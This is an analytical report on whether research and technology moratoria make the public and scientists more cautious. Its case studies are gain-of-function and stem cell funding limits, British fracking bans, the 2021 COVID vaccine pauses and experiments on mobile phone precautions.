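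The career of Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, helps separate the effects of the pause from those of the pandemic. When the pause began, Sutton had just finished controversial bird flu studies and told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed, opened a laboratory in 2017 and proposed a new gain-of-function study the next year. In February 2020 the review committee was satisfied with the study, apart from a few clarifications. That summer, he says, an NIH official told him the agency was not comfortable funding it because of the controversy in the news.

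The NIH's explanation was that the proposal needed further review and arrived near the end of the financial year. In 2021 it paid for a less risky version, which Sutton considered less informative. He has since stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments because "The cost of dealing with the regulations is too high". The pause had not driven him away permanently, but it led to the review process that he later found too burdensome. The pandemic then made the outcome of that process much harder to predict.

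Caution also spread to research that did not alter viruses. In 2021 the United States Agency for International Development announced a $125 million programme to collect unknown animal viruses around the world. Its scientists planned no gain-of-function experiments and no work in China, but two senior Republican senators demanded an end to it, citing earlier funding for Chinese research. The agency cancelled the programme in 2023, before fieldwork began. The senators' concerns came from the dispute over COVID-19, while some White House advisers had other objections. One doubted that scientists could identify future pandemic viruses, and another feared that the discoveries would help people make biological weapons.

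These interviews are good evidence of a retreat but don't measure its size. The available numbers are hard to interpret. Epstein found that only four proposals went through the special review in the seven years after the pause. The reviewers approved two with changes, the third received money only for its less risky parts, and the fourth failed. One would expect so few proposals if scientists were avoiding the review.

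But in a survey of laboratory safety staff, 63 of 361 respondents (17%) said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein suggests that either these respondents misunderstood the definition or most such research was escaping review. If it was escaping review, the caution was less widespread than the interviews imply.

Publication counts do not settle the matter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 on research that added or removed biological functions, about half of them with contributions from US-based authors. A halt to 21 projects would hardly be visible in that total, and the pause never covered most of the research counted.

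Some scientists were also restraining themselves before 2014. In an earlier National Academies survey of 1,570 American life scientists, some said they had dropped projects or collaborations because of the possible misuse of biology. Only 15.7% of those invited took part, so the results may overrepresent people worried about the subject.

### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

The effect of a funding restriction on scientists is easier to measure in stem cell research. Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any kind of tissue, and researchers first isolated human ones in 1998. Many people hoped they would lead to treatments for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. To obtain the cells, researchers had to destroy embryos a few days old, and opponents considered this the taking of human life.

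On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that the government would fund work on stem cell lines that already existed but not on any created later. An early version of *Growing Stem Cells*, by Furman, Murray and Stern, points out that this policy also allowed the first federal funding for the research. Scientists could use newer lines if they found other money, but they often needed separate laboratories, staff and equipment. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist, "I'm limiting my effort in this field" (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*).

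Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They counted how often later papers cited early embryonic stem cell research, and compared American scientists with foreign ones, and this field with others that the policy did not restrict. In the published version (2012), American output was 35 to 40% below the level expected without the policy. American output could still have grown from year to year, because the field was new and expanding.

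Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Furman and colleagues found that the later recovery came from scientists at elite American institutions and those with foreign partners. Both groups were probably better placed to find private money or to use cells they could not study with federal funds. A moderate restriction therefore changed who did the research as well as how much they did. ITIF (2012), a think tank that favours public spending on research, cites the shortfall as evidence that private money does not simply replace federal money.

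The study measures caution within the restricted field. It cannot show whether scientists in neighbouring fields also became more cautious, because it uses some of those fields as an unaffected comparison group. The comparison would have underestimated the damage if the policy had also discouraged research in those fields, and exaggerated it if stem cell scientists had moved into them.

### Counter-funding and public acceptance

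In November 2004, 59% of Californian voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York also set up programmes. Lawsuits held up most of California's money until 2007, so it cannot explain the start of the scientific recovery.

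The blog Science 2.0 complains that Bush's opponents called a limited funding policy a ban and that California rushed to spend money on stem cell research. If the blog is right, the restriction led the state to spend more on the field than the evidence justified, rather than making it more cautious.

Gallup has asked Americans nearly every May since 2002 whether medical research using stem cells from human embryos is morally acceptable. The share who said yes rose from 52% in 2002 to 64% in 2007, while the share who called it morally wrong fell from 39% to 30%. Acceptance was 57% in 2009, two months after Obama removed Bush's limits. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so part of the drop to 57% could be sampling error. The drop also fits the thermostatic model, although Gallup asked about morality, not policy.

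The polls began nine months after Bush's announcement, so they cannot show whether the limits caused an immediate shift. They do rule out a steady rise in moral disapproval while the limits were in force. Attitudes to related technologies also showed little sign of hardening. Over the same years, roughly three in ten Americans found cloning animals acceptable, and about one in ten said the same of cloning humans.

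The limits probably helped supporters of embryo research by giving them something to campaign against, but other factors helped too. Supporters had been trying to influence opinion long before 2001. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* describes a 1990s meeting where scientific advisers discussed how to win government funding with as little public opposition as possible. In 2004 Nancy Reagan spoke in favour of the research while her husband, the former president, had Alzheimer's disease. The actors Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed, and Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's, were also prominent advocates.

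### Why the two restrictions had different results

Patients are part of the explanation. Voters could see people who might benefit from stem cells, and many had relatives with the same diseases. Gain-of-function research might help prevent a future pandemic, but nobody knows whom it would save, and success would be hard to recognise. Virologists therefore had to defend their work largely alone. Europeans' acceptance of gene therapy, which also has identifiable patients, fits this explanation.

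The two kinds of research also raised different concerns. Opponents of stem cell research objected to the destruction of embryos, and people who did not share that objection had little personal reason to worry. A virus that escaped from a laboratory could kill people anywhere, so even a small chance of an escape could justify a wide restriction to people who thought most of the research useful.

Fear of a catastrophe already set gain-of-function research apart from stem cell research in 2017, when the government resumed funding for gain-of-function work, so that fear alone did not keep the restriction in place or make it grow. COVID-19 later made the danger seem real to people who had never heard of the research, and no comparable event affected opinion of stem cells. Two cases are too few to show how much would have changed if the pandemic had come without the earlier pause, but the timing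 suggests that the pandemic had the larger effect.

In 2007 two teams reported that they had turned ordinary human cells into cells much like embryonic ones without using embryos, which also gave scientists a way around the moral dispute over stem cells. The discovery reduced the pressure for a compromise, though public acceptance had already risen. Virologists have safer methods for some questions, such as working with weakened viruses. Lipsitch and his opponents agree that these methods cannot answer every question the riskier experiments address, but they disagree about whether the remaining answers are worth the danger.

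## Fracking in Britain and opinion on similar technologies

The Eurobarometer surveys covered each technology separately, so researchers could only guess whether people's opinion of one influenced their opinion of another. In Britain, researchers asked people directly whether their view of fracking had affected their views of newer energy technologies. The answers are the most direct evidence so far that caution can spread between similar technologies, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a moratorium causes the spread.

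### The moratorium in England

British ministers once promised to go "all out for shale", according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Fracking controversy ‘spills over’ to other technologies* (2023). Companies drilled only a handful of exploration wells and never produced shale gas commercially. In 2011 work at one of the first wells caused earth tremors, and the government halted fracking until the following year. Northern Ireland and Wales restricted it in 2015, and Scotland followed in 2017. Public support had been falling for years by then. Surveys that Westlake and colleagues cite put it at 52% in 2012 and 8% in 2020.

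In August 2019 fracking at Preston New Road in Lancashire caused more tremors, the largest of magnitude 2.9. On 2 November, less than six weeks before a general election, the Conservative government announced an indefinite moratorium in England because nobody could reliably predict or limit the tremors. The government had strongly supported shale gas until then.

Prime Minister Liz Truss lifted the moratorium on 22 September 2022, a few weeks after British gas prices reached a record, according to S&P Global. Members of Parliament revolted, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium about five weeks after she had lifted it.

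The present Labour government intends to make the halt permanent (Holder, 2026, *Energy Independence Bill*). Its Energy Independence Bill would stop the government from issuing new exploration licences, including any that companies could use to frack for shale gas. The bill had its second reading in the House of Commons on 2 December 2026. Reform UK, a right-wing party, still wants Britain to extract the gas.

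The restriction has lasted, but the law has hardly extended it to similar technologies. It covers only operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Companies have applied to fracture rock with smaller volumes at three English sites. Alison Hume, a Labour MP whose constituency includes one of them, argues that the risks are the same. In September 2026 the energy minister, Martin McCluskey, refused to extend the ban to these operations, saying they did not raise the same safety issues (Hayhurst, 2026, *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*). Campaigners had therefore applied their caution about shale gas fracking to the most similar technology, but the government had not. The bill would also end new exploration licences in the North Sea, but as part of the move away from fossil fuels rather than out of concern about tremors.

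### How people interpreted the halt

A moratorium can lead people to infer wider risks and become more cautious only if they believe the authorities have found a danger. *Induced seismicity or political ploy?*, by Devine-Wright, Ryder and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,674 British adults in December 2019, five weeks after the government announced England's fracking moratorium. About three-quarters had heard of the moratorium, 63% supported it and 18% opposed it. When asked why the government had acted, 42% chose the tremors and 29% chose political reasons.

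The survey probably exaggerates how many people accepted the official explanation, because it listed the tremors first for every respondent. Twitter users were far more cynical. Among the tweets analysed, 96 attributed the moratorium to the election, often with suspicion, and only 19 to the tremors. Twitter users are younger and more left-wing than the general population, but residents of Great Altcar, a Lancashire village where a company wanted to drill, also suspected an election ploy. They welcomed the halt but did not trust the government that had ordered it. Such people already thought fracking was dangerous, so the moratorium gave them no new warning.

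The moratorium may also have made people think about fracking less. The number of people tweeting about it rose from under 30 a day to more than 400 when the news broke, then fell back within days. Residents of Great Altcar said neighbours had stopped talking about it. If people have to recall an old controversy before it can affect their opinion of a new technology, a moratorium that ends the argument could reduce that effect. However, the election campaign was competing for attention at the time, so the drop in discussion may have had little to do with the moratorium.

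### Deep geothermal energy and green hydrogen

In June 2021, nineteen months into the moratorium, Westlake and colleagues surveyed 927 people chosen to match the British population by age, sex and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 463 to read about deep geothermal energy and 464 to read about green hydrogen.

The geothermal method in the survey, an "enhanced" system, resembles fracking. Engineers pump fluid into hot, dense rock to open cracks, and the fluid absorbs heat before returning to the surface. Green hydrogen has little in common with this process. Producers make it by splitting water with renewable electricity, and the version in the survey involved no underground storage.

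The researchers distinguished three forms of perception spillover. It is spontaneous when people connect the new technology with fracking without a reminder, prompted when a mention of fracking brings existing opinions to mind, and primed when people make the connection after receiving detailed information about fracking. The survey tested these in order. People first read half a page about their technology, said whether they supported it and explained why. Those who had heard of fracking then said whether it had influenced their opinion. Finally, everyone read about fracking and said again whether they supported the technology.

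| Form of spillover | What the survey counted | Deep geothermal | Green hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Mentioned fracking when giving reasons | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Prompted | Said that fracking had influenced their opinion | Nearly half more negative | 14.5% more positive |
| Primed | Changed their opinion after reading about fracking | 13.7% more negative, 8.8% more positive | 1.5% more negative, 10.3% more positive |

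The 5.8% is 27 people, most of whom opposed geothermal energy. Another 30.8% of the geothermal group mentioned tremors or earthquakes but not fracking. Some may have been thinking of Lancashire, but the description they had just read also mentioned tremors, so their answers are not evidence of spillover. The two people in the hydrogen group who mentioned fracking said hydrogen was better.

The jump from 5.8% to nearly half has two possible explanations. Many people may have made the connection without writing it down, which is how Westlake and colleagues interpret it. But asking people directly about the connection also suggests an answer to them. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have given the answer they thought was expected, and people are often poor judges of what has shaped their opinions.

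The third measure, which does not depend on people's accounts of their own reasoning, showed a small effect. On a seven-point scale where zero is neutral, average support for geothermal energy fell from 0.42 to 0.19 after people read about fracking, which is still slightly favourable. Cohen's *d* was 0.24, meaning that the average change was about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual changes. Some people became more supportive of geothermal energy, and one of them called it "the lesser of two evils".

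Everyone read about fracking, so no group simply answered the same question twice, but the hydrogen group can partly substitute for one that did. Its average fell from 0.81 to 0.74, a change that could easily be due to chance. Subtracting that fall from the geothermal group's leaves a difference of 0.16 points. Even this may be too high, because the averages, unlike the percentages in the table, include people who misread the second question and gave their opinion of fracking instead.

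The sample was also unusually hostile to fracking. After reading about it, 86.6% of respondents opposed it. Devine-Wright and colleagues report that no earlier British survey had found a majority against it, partly because so many people had no firm view. Opinion may have hardened since then, or the description they read may have put respondents off. If respondents disliked fracking more than other Britons did, they would show more spillover.

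### Resemblance or distrust?

The contrast between geothermal energy and hydrogen supports the idea that caution about one technology spreads to others that resemble it. People's opinion of fracking helped to predict their opinion of geothermal energy, even after the researchers allowed for gender, education, politics and environmental attitudes. Adding opinion of fracking to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 13% to 21%. It made no significant difference for hydrogen.

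In two online focus groups with 13 people from South Wales, participants compared geothermal energy with fracking within the first few sentences of discussing it. In the group that discussed hydrogen first, nobody mentioned fracking until geothermal energy came up. One person who disliked drilling and flushing water through rock was happy with the natural hot springs of Iceland and New Zealand. Participants evidently disliked the disturbance of deep rock rather than geothermal heat itself.

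Still, comparing two technologies cannot show how quickly caution fades as technologies become less like fracking. Experts judged which of the two was similar, and the survey did not ask whether respondents agreed. The results for hydrogen could also arise because an alternative looks better next to something people strongly dislike, much as wind and solar power appealed to opponents of nuclear energy.

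Earlier research suggests that distrust of one technology can make people cautious even about technologies that don't physically resemble it. In 2018 researchers held workshops in Cardiff and Norfolk, far from any drilling, on ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Cardiff University study of 2021 used data from these workshops. UKERC's *Fracking may have impacted public trust in new technologies* (2021) reports that the organisers never mentioned fracking, but participants often raised it when discussing both carbon storage, which also puts pipes underground, and enhanced weathering, which involves spreading crushed rock on land to absorb carbon dioxide. The researchers thought these techniques reminded people of fracking because participants suspected that scientists, companies and politicians had promised safety without listening to the public.

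The later survey found no sign that such distrust had harmed opinion of hydrogen, even though governments and companies promote that too. This may be partly because workshop participants had time to discuss who would control a technology, and one person's remark could remind the others of fracking, whereas survey respondents read half a page alone. The workshop evidence is also weaker, because the researchers had gathered it for another purpose and only noticed the pattern afterwards. Together, the studies suggest that people extend their caution mainly to techniques that disturb the ground, and occasionally to others when they discuss whom they can trust.

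This caution did not usually mean rejection. Many focus group participants would accept geothermal energy if operators were open about the risks and controlled them, and if it replaced fossil fuels. These are largely the conditions they thought fracking had failed to meet. Developers are therefore likely to face stricter demands and slower projects because of spillover.

### What the halt itself might add

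None of these results isolates the effect of a moratorium. The 2021 survey measured the combined effect of the English moratorium and the tremors, protests, broken assurances and years of political argument that respondents had also lived through. Nobody had asked the same questions before the moratorium began in November 2019. The Norfolk workshops took place before the English moratorium, but Cardiff had already been under the Welsh one for three years. Westlake and colleagues accept that the Welsh moratorium may have influenced their Welsh focus groups.

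A few remarks suggest that a halt could have an effect of its own. One focus group participant imagined a news story about tremors near a local geothermal site and predicted "the end of the project really, like we saw in Lancashire". This person had learned from fracking that public opposition can stop a project, which is different from learning that drilling is dangerous. Investors and local councils could draw the same conclusion and avoid geothermal energy even if they thought it safe. A survey respondent who lived near a fracking site pointed out that it had caused tremors despite assurances and had then closed. The closure seems to have confirmed to that person that the assurances were worthless.

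Another participant expected opponents of fracking to join campaigns against geothermal energy. A moratorium could make this more likely by showing campaigners that they can win and freeing them to take up a new cause. It could equally remove their reason to stay organised. The UK Energy Research Centre's 2021 article raises the possibility that the halt restored some trust by showing that politicians sometimes listen.

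Britain was a good place to test these ideas because its four nations stopped fracking at different times. If researchers had surveyed people about geothermal energy every year from 2014, they could have checked whether opinion changed in Wales after 2015, in Scotland after 2017 and in England after 2019. By 2021 every nation had a moratorium, and opposition was so high that Westlake and colleagues thought starting to track it would achieve little.

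### Modified organisms and nanotechnology labels

Researchers have also studied spillover outside energy. In *Are attitudes toward labeling nano products linked to attitudes toward GMO?* (2019), Akin and colleagues used a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults and found that people's views of genetically modified organisms were related to their support for labels on products made with nanotechnology. Genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology have little physical resemblance, so if one opinion caused the other, caution can spread between technologies that are less alike than fracking and hydrogen.

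A disposition underlying both opinions would produce the same correlation, as it may have done for Europeans' dislike of modified food and cloned animals. Someone who distrusts large companies or likes to know what is in a purchase may be wary of modified food and also want nanotechnology labelled. In that case, changing one opinion would not change the other. Statistical controls help only if the survey measured the right disposition. The same doubt applies to the link between opinions of fracking and geothermal energy, although the change in opinion after people read about fracking is some evidence of influence.

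People may also want a label without being afraid of the product. Europeans became more optimistic about nanotechnology while their governments were blocking modified crops. An experiment could separate the influence of the modified-food controversy from people's general disposition toward technology by reminding a random half of respondents about modified food before asking everyone about nanotechnology. In the United States, it would still measure the effect of the controversy rather than of a moratorium, because the country never stopped approving modified crops.

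## The vaccine pauses of 2021

In spring 2021, health authorities in Europe and the United States briefly stopped using two COVID-19 vaccines because a few recipients had developed dangerous blood clots. These pauses show the effect of a halt on public opinion more clearly than the moratoria on genetically modified crops or fracking, because they began and ended on known dates while pollsters were already surveying people weekly or even daily. Some European countries never paused, and in most of those that did, people could still get other COVID-19 vaccines, so researchers could compare both countries and vaccines.

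### Two vaccines and a rare clotting disorder

Austria withdrew one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 7 March. Four days later Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the vaccine altogether, and much of Europe soon followed. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) reports that by 10 March the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, knew of 30 cases of clotting among about 5 million recipients, which the agency said was no higher than the rate in the general population. The concern was a rare syndrome that combined clots with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. On 18 March the agency said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed within days.

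In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April. Six of about 6.8 million recipients had developed a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain (Advisory Board, 2021). The agencies lifted the pause ten days later. *Planning and Organization of the COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* is the source for the European dates below.

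| Country | Vaccine | Paused | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | AstraZeneca | 11 March | Never |
| France, Germany, Italy | AstraZeneca | 15 March | 19 March |
| Spain | AstraZeneca | 15 March | 24 March |
| Sweden | AstraZeneca | 16 March | 25 March |
| United States | Johnson & Johnson | 13 April | 23 April |

Officials remained cautious about the AstraZeneca vaccine after the pause ended. In April, 12 of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied restricted its use in younger people.

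### Trust in the paused vaccines

The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines both lost public trust. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) cites YouGov polls in which the share of Italians who thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe rose by 27 points in three weeks, to 43%. Among unvaccinated Americans who were unsure about getting vaccinated, SurveyMonkey's *Poll* found that the share willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 33% in the week before the pause to 17% in the week after it began. Willingness to take the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines rose slightly.

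Behaviour changed too. *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* (Deiana, Geraci and colleagues, 2022) used difference-in-differences to compare daily AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccinations in Italy, which had followed the same pattern until the suspension. The researchers' VoxEU summary, which has the same title, reports that AstraZeneca vaccinations were 55% below the expected level after the four-day halt ended and 58% below it two weeks later.

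Comparing AstraZeneca with Pfizer probably exaggerates the loss. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, describe the Italian result as a shift towards Pfizer. Each person who switched was counted twice, because the switch lowered the AstraZeneca count and raised the Pfizer count. Still, demand for AstraZeneca was lower for at least three weeks after the four-day pause.

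### Willingness to take any COVID-19 vaccine

In Europe, some of the caution spread to COVID-19 vaccination in general. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) draws on a survey that happened to be running in eight countries from 10 to 16 March, which asked people whether they would follow official advice to take an approved vaccine. In the five countries that suspended AstraZeneca (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden), acceptance was 11 percentage points lower after 10 March than on that day. In Hungary, the United Kingdom and the United States, which did not suspend it, acceptance fell by 1 point, well within sampling error. Acceptance had partly recovered by April.

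The 11-point figure depends on a single day's answers from roughly 70 people in each country. If those people were unusually willing to be vaccinated, the estimate is too high. The researchers also counted anyone who moved from "somewhat agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" as no longer accepting vaccination. A separate daily survey in Denmark, which allowed only yes or no answers, found no fall in acceptance. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the suspensions made people less certain about vaccination without making them refuse it.

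Another Danish study compared vaccine acceptance in February and late March and also found no change. Petersen and colleagues argue that the study could have missed a temporary fall, because acceptance had been rising until 10 March and was recovering by the time of the second survey.

Two larger studies support a modest effect. Agosti and colleagues analysed survey answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries. After 16 March, hesitancy (the share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated) rose by 5 to 7.5 percentage points more in the 17 suspending countries than in the other 11. The lower estimates adjust for trust in institutions, and this adjustment could hide part of the effect if the suspensions reduced that trust. The survey recruited people through Facebook, and it ended on 28 March, too early to show whether the difference lasted. Carrieri and colleagues compared weeks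 instead of countries and found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, but most of the effect soon disappeared.

American surveys showed even less change. Reinhart (2021), in *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension*, analysed about 1.5 million responses to a daily Facebook survey. The share of adults who had received a vaccine or would accept one fell by about 1 percentage point and recovered within days. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that the attitudes of 1,143 unvaccinated people, questioned again between 17 and 19 April, were stable or slightly more favourable.

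Some American figures look more alarming because they cover only people who had not been vaccinated. Suppose 20 people in a town of 100 are hesitant and 30 others are vaccinated. The hesitant make up 29% of the 70 who are unvaccinated. When another 20 willing people get vaccinated, the hesitant make up 40% of the remaining 50, although nobody has changed their mind.

Reinhart's data show this problem. Among unvaccinated people, the share who were hesitant because of side effects rose from 22% before the pause to 29% after it began. But the share who said they did not need a vaccine also rose, from 16% to 20%, and news about clots is unlikely to explain that. Much of both increases probably came from willing people getting vaccinated and so leaving the group.

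Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, followed the daily trend in vaccine hesitancy among 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. Hesitancy rose by 0.7 points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Someone who compared only early April with May would have attributed to the pause an increase that began before it.

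The pause may have had more effect on people who were already reluctant to be vaccinated. In *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022) used a Census Bureau survey and found no change in the overall trend in hesitancy, but more concern about safety and effectiveness among hesitant people. Their data ended on 26 April, three days after the pause ended, so they do not show how long the concern lasted.

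### Vaccinations across Europe and the United States

Jain and Lorgelly compared actual vaccinations in 19 European countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine and nine that did not, from January to early May. The pause was associated with a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any vaccine. Neither this difference nor the one for AstraZeneca alone was statistically significant.

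These results rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss. The reported *p*-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of about 6 points for first doses. People in the nine other countries also heard about the suspensions, so the comparison misses any loss of confidence that affected all of Europe. This may be why the study found no drop in AstraZeneca vaccinations while the Italian study found a large one. Jain and Lorgelly saw a shift away from AstraZeneca in both groups of countries.

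A shortage of doses could also explain why surveys showed a fall in willingness but the vaccination totals did not. AstraZeneca had serious supply problems at the time. When more people want a vaccine than can get one, someone else can take the dose that a nervous person refuses. A fall in demand would reduce vaccinations only once supply had caught up.

The United States was closer to that point, and the one study that found a large effect on uptake is American. In a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, Kohler (2022) estimated that the pause led to 11 million fewer vaccinated Americans by mid-June, about 4% of the adult population. The loss was similar for all manufacturers, which would mean that distrust of one vaccine had spread to the others.

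Kohler had no unaffected group for comparison and used a model of how new technologies spread to estimate how many vaccinations there would have been without the pause. If the model overestimated how long demand would last, Kohler attributed to the pause a slowdown that would have happened anyway. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* supports that explanation. It found no effect on people's intentions and concluded that the country was running out of people who were eager to be vaccinated. People might have postponed vaccination without telling pollsters they were hesitant, but a loss as large as Kohler estimated is hard to reconcile with a 1-point dip that lasted a few days.

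South Africa also paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, the only one it was using. *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, on PLOS Blogs, reports that the pause delayed vaccinations by two weeks as a large wave of infections was beginning, but found no study of the consequences. The evidence on attitudes and uptake therefore comes almost entirely from countries where people who distrusted one vaccine could choose another.

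### The pause or the news about clots?

News of the clots and news of the pauses reached the public within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Britain offers a partial test because it kept using AstraZeneca. In *Did Negative News Regarding the Oxford AstraZeneca Vaccine end in Vaccine Hesitancy?*, Comerford, Olivarius and colleagues surveyed British adults just before and just after the suspensions became the main news story. Among people not yet vaccinated, about 83% intended to take a vaccine before and 86% after. The sample was too small to detect a fall of a few points, but alarming news and foreign suspensions evidently did not cause a collapse in willingness to be vaccinated in a country that had not paused the vaccine itself.

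The Italian study also suggests that the official decision was responsible, because early reports of clots had no measurable effect on AstraZeneca vaccinations before the authorities acted. However, the reports had circulated only briefly by then, and Italian searches for "thrombosis" peaked during the suspension. Many people probably learned about the clots because of the pause, so the effect of the pause includes the publicity it created.

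Elsewhere, opinion began to shift before the local authorities acted. In the United States, acceptance stopped rising around 9 April, when the first reports appeared, four days before the pause. Petersen and colleagues found that acceptance in Germany, France, Italy and Sweden began to fall after the Nordic suspensions but before each country's own. It then fell by another 7 points after the national suspension. This second fall is the closest available estimate of the effect of a country's own suspension, although news coverage was also growing. To separate the two causes fully, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either the news alone or the news with a precaution.

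### A warning or a sign that monitoring works?

A pause can alarm people or reassure them. Many unvaccinated Americans took this one as a warning and overestimated the danger. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) reports the guesses of unvaccinated people who were shown official information mentioning "a small number of reports" of clots. 58% guessed that there had been 100 or more reports, though the true figure was six. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's summary of an early version of the study, 48% said the pause had reduced their confidence in vaccine safety.

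After reading about the pause, 34% of respondents surveyed by Salmon and colleagues said it had increased their trust in vaccine safety monitoring, 40% said it had made no difference, and 26% said they trusted the system less. Their answers depended heavily on whether they trusted the CDC.

| Response to information about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
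| Less trust in safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| More willing to take Pfizer or Moderna | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to take Pfizer or Moderna | 22.4% | 63.8% |

The same announcement therefore reassured many people who already trusted the agency and alarmed many who did not. Carrieri and colleagues found a similar division in Europe, where hesitancy rose among people with low trust in science but did not change among those with high trust. In the American study, however, Salmon and colleagues measured trust in the CDC after the pause, which may have changed that trust. Respondents may also have described reactions that had little effect on their decisions. Overall, 43% of unvaccinated respondents said the information made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, but the daily surveys showed no comparable fall.

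There is less evidence on trust in institutions over time. Agosti and colleagues report that trust in governments, the EU, drug companies and health care systems was already falling and reached its lowest point a few days before the main suspensions. It then levelled off or rose slightly, which would fit with the pause having reassured people. But elsewhere in the same article, they report that trust in governments and drug companies fell faster after the suspensions. They followed trust for less than two weeks after the suspensions, which is too short to settle the matter.

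The end of a pause may reassure people more than its beginning. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, compared survey answers from people in and around Luxembourg shortly before and after the European Medicines Agency's statement of 18 March. They estimate that willingness to get vaccinated jumped from about 33% to 82%. The size of the jump is doubtful because the main estimate relies on only about 130 people, and no other European study found a drop nearly as deep as the one this recovery implies. Its direction, however, fits the recovery that Petersen and colleagues saw in April. Most governments resumed vaccination within hours of the statement, so the study cannot show whether people responded to the agency's assurance or to their governments' decisions.

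### From ten days to several years

These pauses are good evidence about the first weeks of a moratorium, when people are deciding what the announcement means, but much weaker evidence about a halt that lasts for years. Regulators finished their reviews before the caution became a habit, and their verdict gave people a reason to change their minds again. Under an indefinite moratorium, regulators may never reach such a verdict. Ten days also left little time for campaigners to organise around the halt, for officials to copy it into other rules, or for researchers to leave the field, as some virologists did after the gain-of-function dispute.

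People also had a strong personal reason to overcome their fear of the vaccines, since vaccination protected them from COVID-19. In Italy, demand for the AstraZeneca vaccine fell less in regions that had suffered more cases. Few technologies offer such an immediate benefit, and genetically modified food did not.

None of the surveys measured whether the pauses had made people more cautious about other medicines or about new technology in general. The widest spread of caution they measured was from one COVID-19 vaccine to the others. An older scare suggests caution can spread further. False reports that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism also reduced the use of other vaccines, according to research that VoxEU and Albanese and colleagues cite. No official halt caused that decline, so a long-running controversy may spread caution even without one.

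## Mobile phone precautions: experiments on whether protection raises fear

Experiments on mobile phones allow a comparison that the vaccine pauses of 2021 did not. Researchers give some people a text about a possible danger and others the same text with a precaution added. Because they assign the versions at random, a consistent difference between the groups must come from the precaution.

### Advice without proven harm

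Mobile phones and their masts exchange radio waves, which can heat body tissue slightly. Most countries follow exposure limits set by an international scientific commission, and researchers have not consistently found harm below those limits. Some uncertainty remains, especially about heavy use over many years. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic".

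Many governments responded by applying the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protection. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018) cites a count in which health authorities in 20 of 35 countries advised people on reducing their exposure. Germany's radiation protection office, for example, suggests keeping calls short, using a headset and preferring a landline. Switzerland set stricter limits for masts near homes and schools, but no country banned the technology.

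Politicians also hoped that precautions would calm the public. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, wrote that a precaution might make the risk seem smaller by increasing trust in the authorities, or people might take it as a sign that the danger was real. They knew of no earlier study that had tested which was right.

### The Innsbruck experiments

In October 2003, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, in Austria, each read one of eight short texts. Every version mentioned a widespread debate about the risks of "electrosmog", a popular name for the fields that phones and other electrical devices produce. It then gave the international commission's assurance that current limits protected the public adequately. One group read about no precaution, while the others also read one of these:

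- The commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities wanted masts kept away from day care centres, schools and hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened (*p* = 0.009). All three precautions had similar effects, although the difference between the first and the basic text alone narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.074). Judging by the published statistics, the overall effect was modest, with the precautions accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

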